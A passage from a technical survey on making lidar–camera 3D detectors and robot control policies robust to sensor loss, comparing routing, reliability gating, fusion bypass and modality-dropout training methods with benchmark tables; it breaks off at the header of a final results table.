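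1. The router projects the query's position onto the lidar grid and onto one of the camera images.
2. It collects the lidar features in a window of 5 by 5 cells, which is about 3 m by 3 m, and the camera features in a window of 15 by 15 positions. It ignores everything else.
3. From these features it computes three probabilities, one for each decoder, and picks the decoder with the highest.
4. That decoder updates the query using only its own tokens, and the final layer predicts the box.

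If dirt blocks the rear half of the lidar, queries behind the car can go to the camera decoder while queries ahead of it still go to the combined decoder. Each query passes through only one decoder, so the detector needs about as much computation as one with a single decoder.

Park and colleagues first train the three decoders for 20 epochs with both sensors working. Every query goes through all three, so the camera decoder learns to find objects without ever using lidar. They then freeze the decoders and train the router for two epochs, removing the lidar in a third of the examples, the cameras in another third, and nothing in the rest. The router is trained to send every query to the camera decoder if the lidar is missing, to the lidar decoder if the cameras are missing, and to the combined decoder otherwise. It therefore learns to recognise a missing sensor, but its training doesn't measure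 which decoder would locate a particular object best.

Park and colleagues tested MoME and its rivals on nuScenes-R, the simulated faults from the 2022 benchmark. These are the mAP scores.

| Detector | All sensors | No lidar | Lidar covers 120° | Objects missing from lidar | No cameras | Mud on cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 67.9 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 39.2 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
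| BEVFusion (MIT) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 67.2 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | not given | not given | 63.6 | not given |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
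| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 65.6 |

In the "no lidar" column, six detectors score almost zero, including some with excellent scores when every sensor works. The other four, UniBEV, MetaBEV, CMT and MoME, were all designed to handle missing sensors. CMT and MetaBEV use dropout training, and MoME trains its decoders separately. CMT combines the streams by attention over tokens, the fourth design in the table of designs, and reaches 38.3 with a single decoder. MoME's extra components add about 4 points, so most of the improvement over zero doesn't require a router.

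MoME nearly meets the 2022 benchmark's standard that a fusion system missing one sensor should do no worse than a system built for the remaining sensor alone. It scores 42.5 without lidar, compared with 34.9 for the camera detector DETR3D, although the two use different image networks. Without cameras it scores 63.6, slightly below the 64.9 that Liang and colleagues measured for a lidar-only detector.

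The gains on some other faults are tiny. When objects were missing from the lidar, MoME beat CMT by only 0.3. In that test, MoME's router sent 90% of queries to the combined decoder, compared with 94% when there was no fault. This makes sense because deleting the points on a car leaves the points on the road around it, which are still in the router's window. With mud on the cameras, SparseFusion, which has no router, did better than MoME.

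Park and colleagues also tested MoME in the simulated weather of nuScenes-C.

| Detector (mAP) | Fog | Snow | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 43.8 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D | 53.2 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| TransFusion | 53.7 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 54.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 54.8 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| CMT | 66.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 |
| MoME | 67.9 | 63.5 | 65.2 |

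MoME has the best score in each column, but routing probably isn't the reason. The router sent 94% to 99% of queries to the combined decoder in all three conditions. MoME led CMT by 0.9 to 1.6 points, and its lead was already 0.9 in clear weather. On real night scenes, where the router sent 99% of queries to the combined decoder, MoME scored 43.0 and the best competing model scored 45.1.

### A damaged lidar can be worse than none

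The supplementary results for MoME include another case, like MambaFusion's, in which a partial fault did more harm than total loss. CMT scored 35.0 with the lidar cut to a 60° sector and 38.3 with no lidar at all.

MoME avoids this problem, scoring 44.0 with the 60° sector and 42.5 with no lidar, because its router attends to small windows. Park and colleagues also tried a router that attends to the whole scene. It did just as well when all the lidar was gone (42.3), but with a 120° sector left it scored 25.7, against 50.6 for the router with windows and 43.9 for CMT, which has no router. A router that uses evidence from the wrong place can therefore be worse than no router. With the windows, MoME sent 62% of queries to the camera decoder in the 120° test, close to the two thirds of the circle that the lidar no longer covered.

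The windows don't help when the damage is spread evenly. The lidar on the nuScenes car has 32 beams, each scanning at a different vertical angle. With four beams left, MoME still scored 55.0. With one beam left, it scored 30.5, which is 12 points lower than with the lidar removed, so an engineer could improve the result by discarding the last beam. A single beam still puts a few lidar points in many of the windows, so the router probably keeps choosing the combined decoder, although Park and colleagues don't report its choices for this fault.

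Park and colleagues did not test the router on frozen sensors. A repeated camera image has normal-looking features in every window, and missing sensors were the only failures in the router's training, so there is no evident reason it would avoid a frozen stream. Liang and colleagues did test stuck cameras, and BEVFusion lost only 1.7 points with half of the frames out of date. But that test used recorded data and a working lidar, which supplied most of the accuracy.

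### Adding information about the whole scene

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses the same three kinds of decoder but gives the router a second input, a vector from a small transformer that summarises the whole scene. The router combines this vector with local evidence around each query. During training, a contrastive loss pulls the vector towards a text description of the scene's conditions, such as the weather and the time of day, and pushes it away from descriptions of other scenes. The detector needs no text when it runs.

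The extra input raised mAP on clear data from 70.8 to 71.1, which is too little to show much. When Zhao and colleagues removed the text training and left the rest in place, the score fell to 69.6, below the version with no scene vector at all. Under simulated weather the results look better:

| Detector (mAP) | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 68.5 | 54.1 | 66.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
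| CMT | 70.3 | 61.4 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

The headline gain of 7.8 points over CMT in fog may be an error. Park and colleagues report CMT scores of 66.3 in fog and 62.6 in snow. Zhao and colleagues list the same two scores under sunlight and rain, although the two papers agree on BEVFusion's scores. One of the papers may have put CMT's scores in the wrong columns. If CMT's fog score is really 66.3, the gain is 2.9 points.

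Zhao and colleagues don't compare SARFusion with MoME, the most similar method. Going by the results in the two papers, SARFusion scores 1.3 points higher than MoME in both fog and snow, and 3.1 points higher in strong sunlight. Zhao and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art results under sensor failure, but they report accuracy only for weather and lighting. For a failed lidar or camera, they show which decoder the router chose. It mostly chose the right one, but this doesn't show how many objects that decoder detected.

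### Weighting streams by reliability

A softer alternative to choosing a decoder is to keep one fused representation and turn down the unreliable stream. ReliFusion, from Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, computes a score between 0 and 1 for each sensor. Its training compares matching camera and lidar data with corrupted data, so that the scores fall when a stream is bad. The fused features are

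fused = c_lidar × (camera queries attending to lidar features) + c_camera × (lidar queries attending to camera features)

where c_lidar and c_camera are the two scores. This formula has a weakness when the lidar dies. Suppose c_lidar correctly drops to 0. The first term disappears, and the second is supposed to carry the camera information. But its queries come from the dead lidar. If those queries are all zeros, every attention score is equal, and each location receives the same plain average of the camera features. Position information in the queries could prevent this, though the published equations for this step include none.

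Sadeghian and colleagues report a modest 24.6 mAP under complete lidar loss, compared with 42.5 for MoME and 34.9 for DETR3D. The reliability scores account for only 4.2 of the 24.6 points. Combining the six camera views and several past frames contributed 12.1, so gains credited to fusion can come partly from memory. The paper also gives two different NDS values for this test, 28.7 and 39.7.

Sadeghian and colleagues list BEVFusion at 12.4 without lidar, where Park and colleagues measured 0.0. The difference is probably due to training, because the other lidar-fault scores that Sadeghian and colleagues list for BEVFusion match those that Liang and colleagues published after fault training. ReliFusion still scored 65.9 mAP with only the front camera working, but the tests never removed every camera.

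A single score per sensor also cannot distinguish the covered half of a snowy lens from the clear half. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) instead estimate reliability for each position in the image. They start from an existing detector that uses lidar and 4D radar (radar that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed), freeze most of it, and add a camera.

No dataset marks every unreliable pixel, so the method derives its reliability targets indirectly. Each training image is labeled as clean, partly covered or fully covered. The network learns to produce camera features that agree with the lidar and radar features at the same place in clean images and disagree with them in fully covered ones. The degree of agreement becomes the training target for a small network that predicts reliability R from the camera alone. The detector multiplies each camera feature by 0.2 + 0.8R,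 so a feature at a completely unreliable position keeps 20% of its strength.

The tests use K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real rain, fog, sleet and snow. The scores below are average precision for cars in bird's-eye view and are not comparable with the nuScenes scores. L4DR and 3D-LRF are the two lidar–radar detectors that RAF extends.

| Camera view | L4DR, no camera | L4DR with plain camera fusion | L4DR with RAF | 3D-LRF, no camera | 3D-LRF with plain camera fusion | 3D-LRF with RAF |
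|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

With plain fusion, both detectors performed worse with a covered camera than with no camera. RAF removed almost all of that harm, coming within half a point of the camera-free version of each detector. That version is the right target because a fully covered lens provides no useful information. These results are also better evidence than results from simulated fog, since the weather was real and affected all the sensors together.

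The gate works only because of its training targets. When the researchers kept the gate but trained it on detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, which is worse than with no gate. But the targets come from lidar and radar, and the method has no such gate for either sensor. Park and colleagues leave lidar and radar reliability to future work, and their main experiments never remove either sensor.

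### Skipping the fusion step

When a sensor fault is flagged, the software can skip fusion. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) modifies BEVFusion (MIT) so that its camera and lidar grids have the same number of features. If both sensors work, the detector averages the grids. If one is missing, it passes the other grid straight to the shared final layers. For example, if a feature is 0.8 in both grids, the average is also 0.8. If the lidar then fails, averaging the camera grid with zeros would reduce the feature to 0.4, while skipping fusion keeps it at 0.8.

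The final layers train on a shuffled mixture of inputs from both sensors together, from lidar alone and from cameras alone. Essl and colleagues compared the result with the original design, which concatenates the grids, and with UniBEV, which merges them using normalised weights for each feature.

| Sensors working (mAP) | BEVFusion (MIT) | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
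| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The method nearly eliminates the harm from losing the cameras but helps much less when lidar is lost. Its score of 20.0 without lidar is far below the 35.6 that Kumar and colleagues measured for BEVFusion's camera-only version. Essl and colleagues froze the feature extractors and retrained only the later layers for three epochs. If the camera extractor had learned too little during joint training, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing the later layers could not recover what was missing.

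They also tested the design on MultiCorrupt, which applies faults such as fog, motion blur, missing lidar beams and misalignment at three levels of severity. On their summary measure, average retention of NDS, averaging comes first with 76.8%, followed by UniBEV with 76.6% and concatenation with 74.9%. If the methods are ranked by the mean of the fifteen raw scores instead, taking the larger of the two features in each cell comes first at 53.8, followed by averaging at 53.2, concatenation at 52.7 and UniBEV at 52.5. UniBEV's retention is high partly because it starts from a lower score. The differences are small on both measures, and these results don't suggest that the choice between averaging and similar operations matters much for noisy data. Whether the final layers have trained with one stream missing matters far more.

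### What the tests cover and what the designs cost

The word "robust" appears in nearly all of this work, but the tests behind it differ.

| Detector | Complete lidar loss | Complete camera loss | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liang) | Only in later tests: 0.0 mAP | Only in later tests: 56.2 mAP | Not in the original paper |
| MoME | 42.5 mAP | 63.6 mAP | Simulated, plus real rain and night |
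| ReliFusion | 24.6 mAP | Not tested | Not tested |
| SB-BEVFusion | 20.0 mAP | 64.5 mAP | Simulated fog |
| SARFusion | Router choices only | Router choices only | Simulated |
| RAF | Not tested | Fully covered lens, real weather | Real |

MoME has the strongest results of the six for a machine that may lose its lidar entirely, and RAF has the most convincing results for a dirty camera. Neither result is much evidence of how the method would handle the other problem.

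Separate decoders add little time if a router chooses among them. MoME took 270 milliseconds per frame with a single decoder, 274 with a router choosing among its three decoders, and 310 with all three running. RAF slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second, though nearly all of the slowdown came from adding a camera.

MoME's three decoders are hard to coordinate without a router, because the model then has to choose among their outputs by confidence, and their confidence scores aren't on the same scale. Removing the router lowered its mAP with all sensors working from 71.2 to 33.4. SARFusion's fell from 71.1 to 52.4 in a similar test. The unrouted MoME had a retention of 113%, but only because its mAP with working sensors was so low. SARFusion reached only 65.7 mAP when everything was trained at once, which was worse than training in stages.

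Designing for sensor loss can lower accuracy on clean data, but it does not always do so. UniBEV scored about 4 points lower than BEVFusion (MIT) with both sensors working. SB-BEVFusion gained half a point of mAP and lost 0.6 of NDS, and MoME was slightly better than CMT on both metrics.

### From detection to control

These results are all open-loop, and no experiment in these papers tests how a change in mAP affects driving. There are good reasons not to assume that the same ranking would hold for driving.

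After losing its lidar, a detector that finds nothing may be more dangerous than one that produces many false boxes, even though both could have an mAP of zero. If the detector outputs no boxes, the planner receives the same input as on an empty road, whereas false boxes would make the car brake.

Routing could also cause errors that don't show up in single frames. MoME chooses a decoder separately for each query in each frame. If a query near the edge of a blocked area alternates between the camera decoder and the combined one, the estimated distance to a car may jump back and forth, because depth estimates from cameras alone are less accurate. The planner could then treat those jumps as motion. Nobody has measured how often this happens or whether smoothing the choice over time would fix it.

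Delay also matters. MoME needs 274 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.8 m in that time. An open-loop test pauses the recording until the detector finishes, so a slow model gets the same score as a fast one if both output the same boxes.

A policy that outputs steering directly may have no object queries to route. The gates and the bypass are the easiest parts to transfer. A driving policy can gate each cell of a top-down grid, and a recurrent policy can use gates to decide how much of a new reading enters its memory. In both cases, the work on car detectors suggests training the layers after the gate on the inputs they will receive when it closes.

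## Training with streams removed at random

Dropout training removes streams at random so that the later layers of a network can learn to work without them. Engineers have used it in object detectors for driving, such as CMT and MetaBEV, in driving models that predict traffic, and in control policies.

### The procedure

A single training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of examples. Each contains readings from every stream and a target, such as the expert's action.
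2. For each example, draw an availability pattern at random, with a one for each stream to keep and a zero for each stream to remove.
3. Remove the streams marked zero, either by setting their features to zero or by leaving out their tokens.
4. Rescale the remaining features, or give the network the pattern as an availability mask. Some methods skip this step.
5. Compute the loss against the original target.
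6. Update the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

The target stays the same when a stream disappears, so the network has to work out the same action from less information. Over many steps, training minimises

total loss = Σ p(c) × L(c)

where the sum runs over the patterns c, p(c) is the probability of drawing a pattern, and L(c) is the average loss when only the streams in that pattern are present. In reinforcement learning the loss depends on rewards instead of an expert's actions, but the other steps are the same.

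Three streams can be present or missing in 2³ = 8 patterns, or 7 without the one where all are missing. Each stream is present in 4 of those 7, so if the 7 are equally likely, it is present with probability 4/7, or about 57%. A common alternative is to remove each stream independently with a fixed probability, which produces very different training data.

| Streams left, out of three | All 7 patterns equally likely | Each stream removed 10% of the time |
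|---|---|---|
| Three | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Two | 42.9% | 24.3% |
| One | 42.9% | 2.7% |
| None | 0% | 0.1% |

When each of three sensors is removed independently in 10% of training examples, any given pair is missing while the third remains in only 0.9% of them. If fog can disable the camera and the lidar at once, the engineer may want to remove those two together more often.

### ModDrop

In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to a system that recognises 20 Italian gestures from videos of the hands, the positions of body joints, and speech. They first trained a separate network for each stream, then connected these networks to shared layers whose starting weights averaged the separate predictions. Finally, they trained everything together, setting each stream to zero 10% of the time.

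The aim is to minimise the sum of the losses for every subset of streams, which would take 2ⁿ loss calculations per example for n streams. Removing streams at random means calculating only one of these losses at a time.

| Missing stream | Accuracy without ModDrop | Accuracy with ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Left-hand video | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Right-hand video | 81.3% | 85.4% |
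| Both hand videos | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| Body joints | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| Speech | 84.1% | 92.6% |

Both networks in the table also used ordinary dropout on individual inputs, so the difference between them comes from removing whole streams during training. Without ModDrop, the score fell 58 points when the body joints were lost. The other streams were enough to reach at least 92.8%, so at least 54 of those points were lost because the network relied too much on the joints.

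ModDrop helped much less with noisy data than with missing data. When Neverova and colleagues corrupted half of the body-joint data, accuracy was 93.3% without ModDrop and 94.3% with it.

They also worked out how random removal changes the loss of a simple one-layer network. To a first approximation, it subtracts a term that depends on the products of different streams' contributions to the output. Suppose two streams together have to contribute 4. If one stream supplies all of it, the product is 4 × 0 = 0, but if each supplies 2, the product is 4 and the loss is lower. Training therefore favours splitting the contribution between streams that carry overlapping information. For independent streams, the products average out to zero, so the term has no effect.

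### Sensor Dropout and its rescaling

ModDrop trains a network for each stream before combining them. Liu and colleagues argued that this suits a fixed dataset better than reinforcement learning, where a policy's actions determine what data it gets. A camera policy and a laser policy trained separately would learn from different situations. Liu and colleagues' method, Sensor Dropout, trains the combined policy from the start. It draws one of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets of the n sensors, so the policy always has at least one sensor.

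Sensor Dropout also multiplies the remaining features by

scale = number of features from all streams / number of features from the streams present

In the simulated racing car, images supplied 87.9% of the fused features. If the images are removed, the remaining 12.1% of the features are multiplied by 1/0.121, or about 8.3. Removing the other two streams instead means the image features are multiplied by only 1/0.879, or about 1.14.

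Scaling by 8.3 is meant to keep the sums in the next layer about as large as before. This works if the features mostly push those sums in the same direction. If positive and negative contributions tend to cancel, the typical size of a sum grows with the square root of the number of features, so a scale of √8.3, or about 2.9, would be enough. Scaling by 8.3 also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 in a speed feature becomes 0.83.

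Each pattern makes the network behave as a different policy, which Liu and colleagues call a sub-policy. If the sub-policies disagree, the car jerks when a sensor fails. They therefore added an auxiliary loss:

auxiliary loss = λ × Σ (action under this pattern − action under the best pattern)²

The sum runs over the training batch, and λ sets the weight given to agreement. The method finds the best pattern using the critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of an action. The pattern with the highest total estimate over the batch provides the target actions for the others.

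Training a sub-policy to match the best one can fail when it lacks the information the best one uses. Suppose the camera shows whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the best sub-policy steers −1 or +1 accordingly. A sub-policy with no camera can't tell the two cases apart, so it minimizes the squared error by outputting their average, 0, which steers straight at the obstacle. Liu and colleagues didn't have this problem because their track had no obstacles or other cars.

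### What the racing tests measured

In the main result, sensor noise reduced the score by 51.7% for a baseline and by 9.8% for a network trained with Sensor Dropout. The baseline used three policies, one for each sensor, and a selector that chose among them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout training. Combining sensors can average out some noise, which may explain part of the network's advantage. The test also added mild noise to working sensors, so it provides little evidence about the effect of losing one.

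Liu and colleagues tested sensor loss separately by blocking sensors and rescaling the rest, and all the faults were flagged. A combined policy without dropout training did badly when it lost the images, and ordinary dropout on individual features helped only a little. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with both images and laser blocked.

That last result is less surprising given that the policy still received 10 numbers describing the car's physical state. These include its position and heading relative to the centre of the track, which is much of what a driver needs on an empty road. Blocking the images also multiplied the other features by about 8.3, and only the policy with Sensor Dropout had been trained on such large values, so the rescaling itself may have caused some of the other policies' failures. Simulated drives cannot establish Liu and colleagues' claim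 that their method "guarantees functionality" after a partial sensor failure.

They also measured dependence with gradients, which show how much the action changes when an input changes slightly. They divided the average gradient for the physical state and laser by the gradient for the images, so a ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity. In the test environment, dropout training lowered the ratio from 1.72 to 1.09 for NAF and from 1.47 to 1.17 for DDPG, both reinforcement learning algorithms.

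A ratio above 1 suggests that the original policies depended more on the physical state and laser, yet those policies did badly when they lost the images. Both can be true because a gradient measures the effect of a small change in a working sensor's reading, while blocking replaces the whole stream. Gradients also depend on units, so expressing a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its gradient 1,000 times larger without changing the policy's behaviour.

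The variance of the actions across sub-policies is easier to interpret, since it measures how much the command changes when sensors come and go.

| Variance across sub-policies | No dropout training | Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout and auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAF, steering | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| NAF, acceleration | 0.456 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| DDPG, steering | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
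| DDPG, acceleration | 0.571 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

Dropout training produced almost all of the improvement in steering for DDPG, but most of the improvement for NAF came from the auxiliary loss. Low variance means only that the sub-policies agree, and they could agree on a bad action.

### Whether the policy knows what is missing

If a network receives an availability mask and has enough capacity, the removal rate doesn't change the best action for any pattern that occurs in training. The network can compute a separate function for each pattern, so training can minimise each L(c) in the total loss independently. Multiplying L(c) by a positive p(c) doesn't change which function minimises it. With a squared-error loss, the best action for a pattern is the expert's average action given the remaining readings, whether the pattern appeared in 1% of the examples or 50%.

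Without a mask, a real reading and a filler value can look identical, and the network has to give one answer for both. Suppose fog has turned the camera image grey, and a policy chooses how hard to brake on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2% of these scenes a working lidar reads 0 because something is touching the bumper, and the expert brakes fully. When training removes the lidar, the software also fills in 0. The expert's average braking over all the foggy scenes is 0.1. If training removes the lidar with probability r, the best answer to a reading of 0 is

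[(1 − r) × 0.02 × 1 + r × 0.1] / [(1 − r) × 0.02 + r]

| Removal rate | Braking without a mask | With a mask, lidar really reads 0 | With a mask, lidar missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 |

Without the mask, more dropout training makes the car brake less for a real object at its bumper. A filler value that no working sensor can produce would work as well as the mask, because the network could distinguish it from a real reading.

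The result for masks has limits. A real network has limited capacity and training data, so it tends to fit common patterns better than rare ones. It also learns the best action for streams removed at random, and that action may not be cautious enough when a hard scene caused the loss.

### How often and for how long

Engineers also have to choose how the removal rate changes during training and how long each removal lasts. Starting at zero and raising the rate gradually lets the policy learn the task before it has to handle missing streams. Lowering the rate again towards the end lets the policy finish training with every sensor, but it may then go back to relying mostly on one stream.

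How long a stream stays off matters most in reinforcement learning. If training removes the camera for one step at a time, the policy can learn that the picture will probably return soon, so it may be best to keep driving at full speed. If the camera stays off for the rest of the episode, it may be better to slow down. The best action therefore depends on how losses start and end, even for a policy with a mask and unlimited capacity. This dependence disappears if the pattern of missing streams is fixed for a whole episode, because each pattern is then effectively a separate task.

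A policy that receives several past readings can fill a one-step gap with the previous reading. Training on short gaps therefore does little to prepare it for permanent loss of a camera. The best guide to how long training gaps should be is a log of how long real faults last.

### Legged robots and arms

In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tested dropout training on a wider range of tasks. Their network turns each camera's image into one vector and combines the vectors with a transformer. When a camera is missing, its vector is left out. Small sensors, such as those on the joints, share a single vector computed from their readings and a mask that marks which of them are available.

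The researchers added the mask because training was unstable. When they gave each small sensor its own token on a simulated walking task, only one of the five training runs with 16 attention heads succeeded, and none did with 4 or 8 heads.

For each training example, the method chooses a random subset of the streams, never all of them, and removes each stream in the subset with probability p. If every subset size is equally likely, a given stream is in the subset half the time, so training removes it with probability p/2.

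The clearest results come from simulated arms and mobile manipulators with four image streams, colour and depth from each of two cameras. The researchers compared the same network with and without dropout training, a comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' noise test. The table gives the average success rate after losing one image stream. The reference policy is a standard one with all its sensors. The "reconstruction" policy also had dropout training but learned to redraw the missing images.

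| Task | Reference, nothing lost | No dropout training | Reconstruction | Dropout training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Pick up household objects | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Stack cubes | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Open a drawer | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Open a door | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Dropout training raised the average from 0.19 to 0.81. When only one of the four image streams remained, the method kept about 70–80% of the reference performance on average. It did better with a camera viewing the whole scene than with one on the robot.

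Peri and colleagues also tested Cassie, a real two-legged robot. They disabled sensors on its shin and tarsus joints, which have no motors, and gave the original policy zeros in place of the readings. Each entry is the average of only two trials. At the commanded speeds, the walk should take 9.72 seconds and the turn 24 seconds.

| Sensors lost | Walk 2.43 m, original policy | Walk 2.43 m, dropout training | Full turn, original policy | Full turn, dropout training |
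|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 s | 10.07 s | 25.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.25 s | Fell | 25.2 s |
| Left tarsus | 12 s | 7.75 s | 30.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.21 s | Fell | 25.4 s |
| Right tarsus | 13 s | 8.11 s | 32.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.73 s | Fell | 25.4 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.65 s | Fell | 25.4 s |

The robot stayed upright, which is the important result. It followed the commanded speed less well, walking at about 0.32 m/s instead of 0.25 with all four sensors lost. The policy's memory of earlier readings may also have helped. Cutting the power is not a safe alternative, because this robot falls over without it.

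Predicting the missing readings worked less well. In simulation, predictions based on the last ten steps were accurate for the first 5–10 steps after the loss but became much worse around steps 15–20, and the robot fell after about 250 steps. Peri and colleagues suggest that small errors led the robot into states that were rare in the predictor's training data, where the prediction errors grew.

Adding the transformer and dropout training increased training time from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube, but only from 70 to 70.1 hours for Cassie. The method assumes that another system has already detected the fault and that the remaining sensors carry enough information to act. The researchers never removed sensors that Cassie's low-level controller needed.

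### Removing individual readings

Some methods remove single readings instead of whole streams. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a policy called MSTA for a four-legged robot. The policy takes as input 49 numbers from each of the last 15 steps, including joint angles, joint speeds, the direction of gravity and foot contact. Each number becomes a token, and training removes a fixed share of the 735 tokens at random.

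MSTA first learns to copy a teacher policy that has access to the simulator's exact data. In the second stage, it acts on its own, and the teacher supplies the right action for each state it reaches, much as in DAgger. After trying several combinations, the researchers removed 75% of the tokens in the first stage and 50% in the second. The table gives average rewards, relative to the teacher's, for MSTA and two alternatives. One replaces missing readings with a learned token instead of leaving them out, and the other uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

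| Readings missing in the test | MSTA, tokens left out | Learned token | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Losing half the readings at random is much easier to handle than a dead sensor. If each reading has a 50% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all 15 readings from one joint sensor is about 1 in 33,000. At least one of the last three readings remains 87.5% of the time, and joints don't move far in three steps of 0.02 seconds.

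The researchers therefore also removed entire types of sensor reading. MSTA performed well without joint speeds, rotation rate, foot contact or its own previous action, but it depended more on joint angles and the direction of gravity. It could lose several joint sensors before its performance fell sharply. The researchers also ran it on a real robot, but they first cut its inputs to the most useful readings and fine-tuned it, so that run didn't test sudden sensor loss. Like Peri and colleagues' method, MSTA needs a separate system to detect faults.

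The learned token's score of 0.30 with no readings missing is the most unexpected result in the table. This is probably because training always removed a fixed share of the readings, so the network never saw a complete set and came to depend on the tokens that marked the gaps. Dropout training should include examples with no readings missing.

### Training on wrong readings

Removing a stream during training prepares a policy for missing data, but a sensor that fails silently sends wrong data instead. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated faults of both kinds. The network is a virtual sensor, which uses a car's existing sensors to estimate something that would be expensive to measure directly. Here it estimated either the sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going, or the sideways speed from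 which software can compute that angle.

The network receives one second of data from 11 signals at 20 readings per second. In pretraining, the researchers corrupt about 10% of the data and train the network to reconstruct the original values. They use three faults:

- They replace a signal with its average, which is similar to removing it.
- They add a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction.
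- They add random noise.

They then freeze most of the network and train its final layers to make the estimate. The network gets no availability mask, so it has to handle all these faults without a signal that they have occurred.

On recorded laps, a network pretrained only with the first fault, a signal stuck at its average, did best when that fault occurred. But when a signal had a constant offset on a track that wasn't in the training data, the same network did worse than one with no pretraining. Pretraining with all three faults gave the best results for offsets. It also helped with a fault that wasn't in training, a signal that reads twice its true value.

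Brandt and colleagues also tested the virtual sensor in a real self-driving Lexus in a test area. They corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time and fed the resulting estimates to the car's controller. With a network that had not been pretrained, the safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car left the virtual track on the second. With the pretrained network, the car stayed on course. But even this network produced unstable driving when the forward-speed sensor was faulty, so the method can't compensate for every sensor fault.

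The test in the car can't show how much of the benefit came from pretraining and how much from practising on faults, because the other network had neither. The recorded laps separate the two effects, and they suggest that an engineer should train on the faults the machine is likely to have, since a policy that has learned to ignore a missing lidar may still rely on one whose readings are off by 5 metres.

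### Choosing which stream to remove

Random removal treats every stream alike, but policies often depend on one far more than the rest. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, published in October 2026, removes the stream the policy currently depends on most. The researchers tested this method on a real two-armed robot. Its VLA receives three streams: images from three cameras, motor currents and a written instruction.

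The method measures dependence from attention. For each stream, it adds up the attention weights on that stream's tokens, averaged over the layers and attention heads, and divides by the total for all streams. The three shares therefore add up to 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take the stream that had the largest share in the previous step.
2. Remove that stream from each example with probability ρ.
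3. Run the network and compute the shares again.
4. Compute the loss as the ordinary task loss minus 0.001 × H, where H is the entropy of the shares.
5. Update the network and record the stream that now has the largest share.

Entropy is −Σ s × log(s), where s is a stream's share of the attention. It is 0 when one stream has all the attention and highest, at log 3 (about 1.1), when the three shares are equal. The extra term therefore rewards balanced attention. The removal rate ρ starts at 0, reaches 0.6 at step 60,000, begins to fall at step 240,000, and returns to 0 at step 300,000, when training ends.

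The researchers compared the method with ordinary training and with random removal. They gave each policy five trials at each of six tasks. For the vision-loss test, they removed all three camera images with 10% probability each time the policy produced a new chunk of actions. They did not run this test on the policy trained with random removal because it already failed at most tasks with every sensor working.

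| Successes out of 5 | Ordinary, all sensors | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, all sensors | Targeted, vision loss | Random, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
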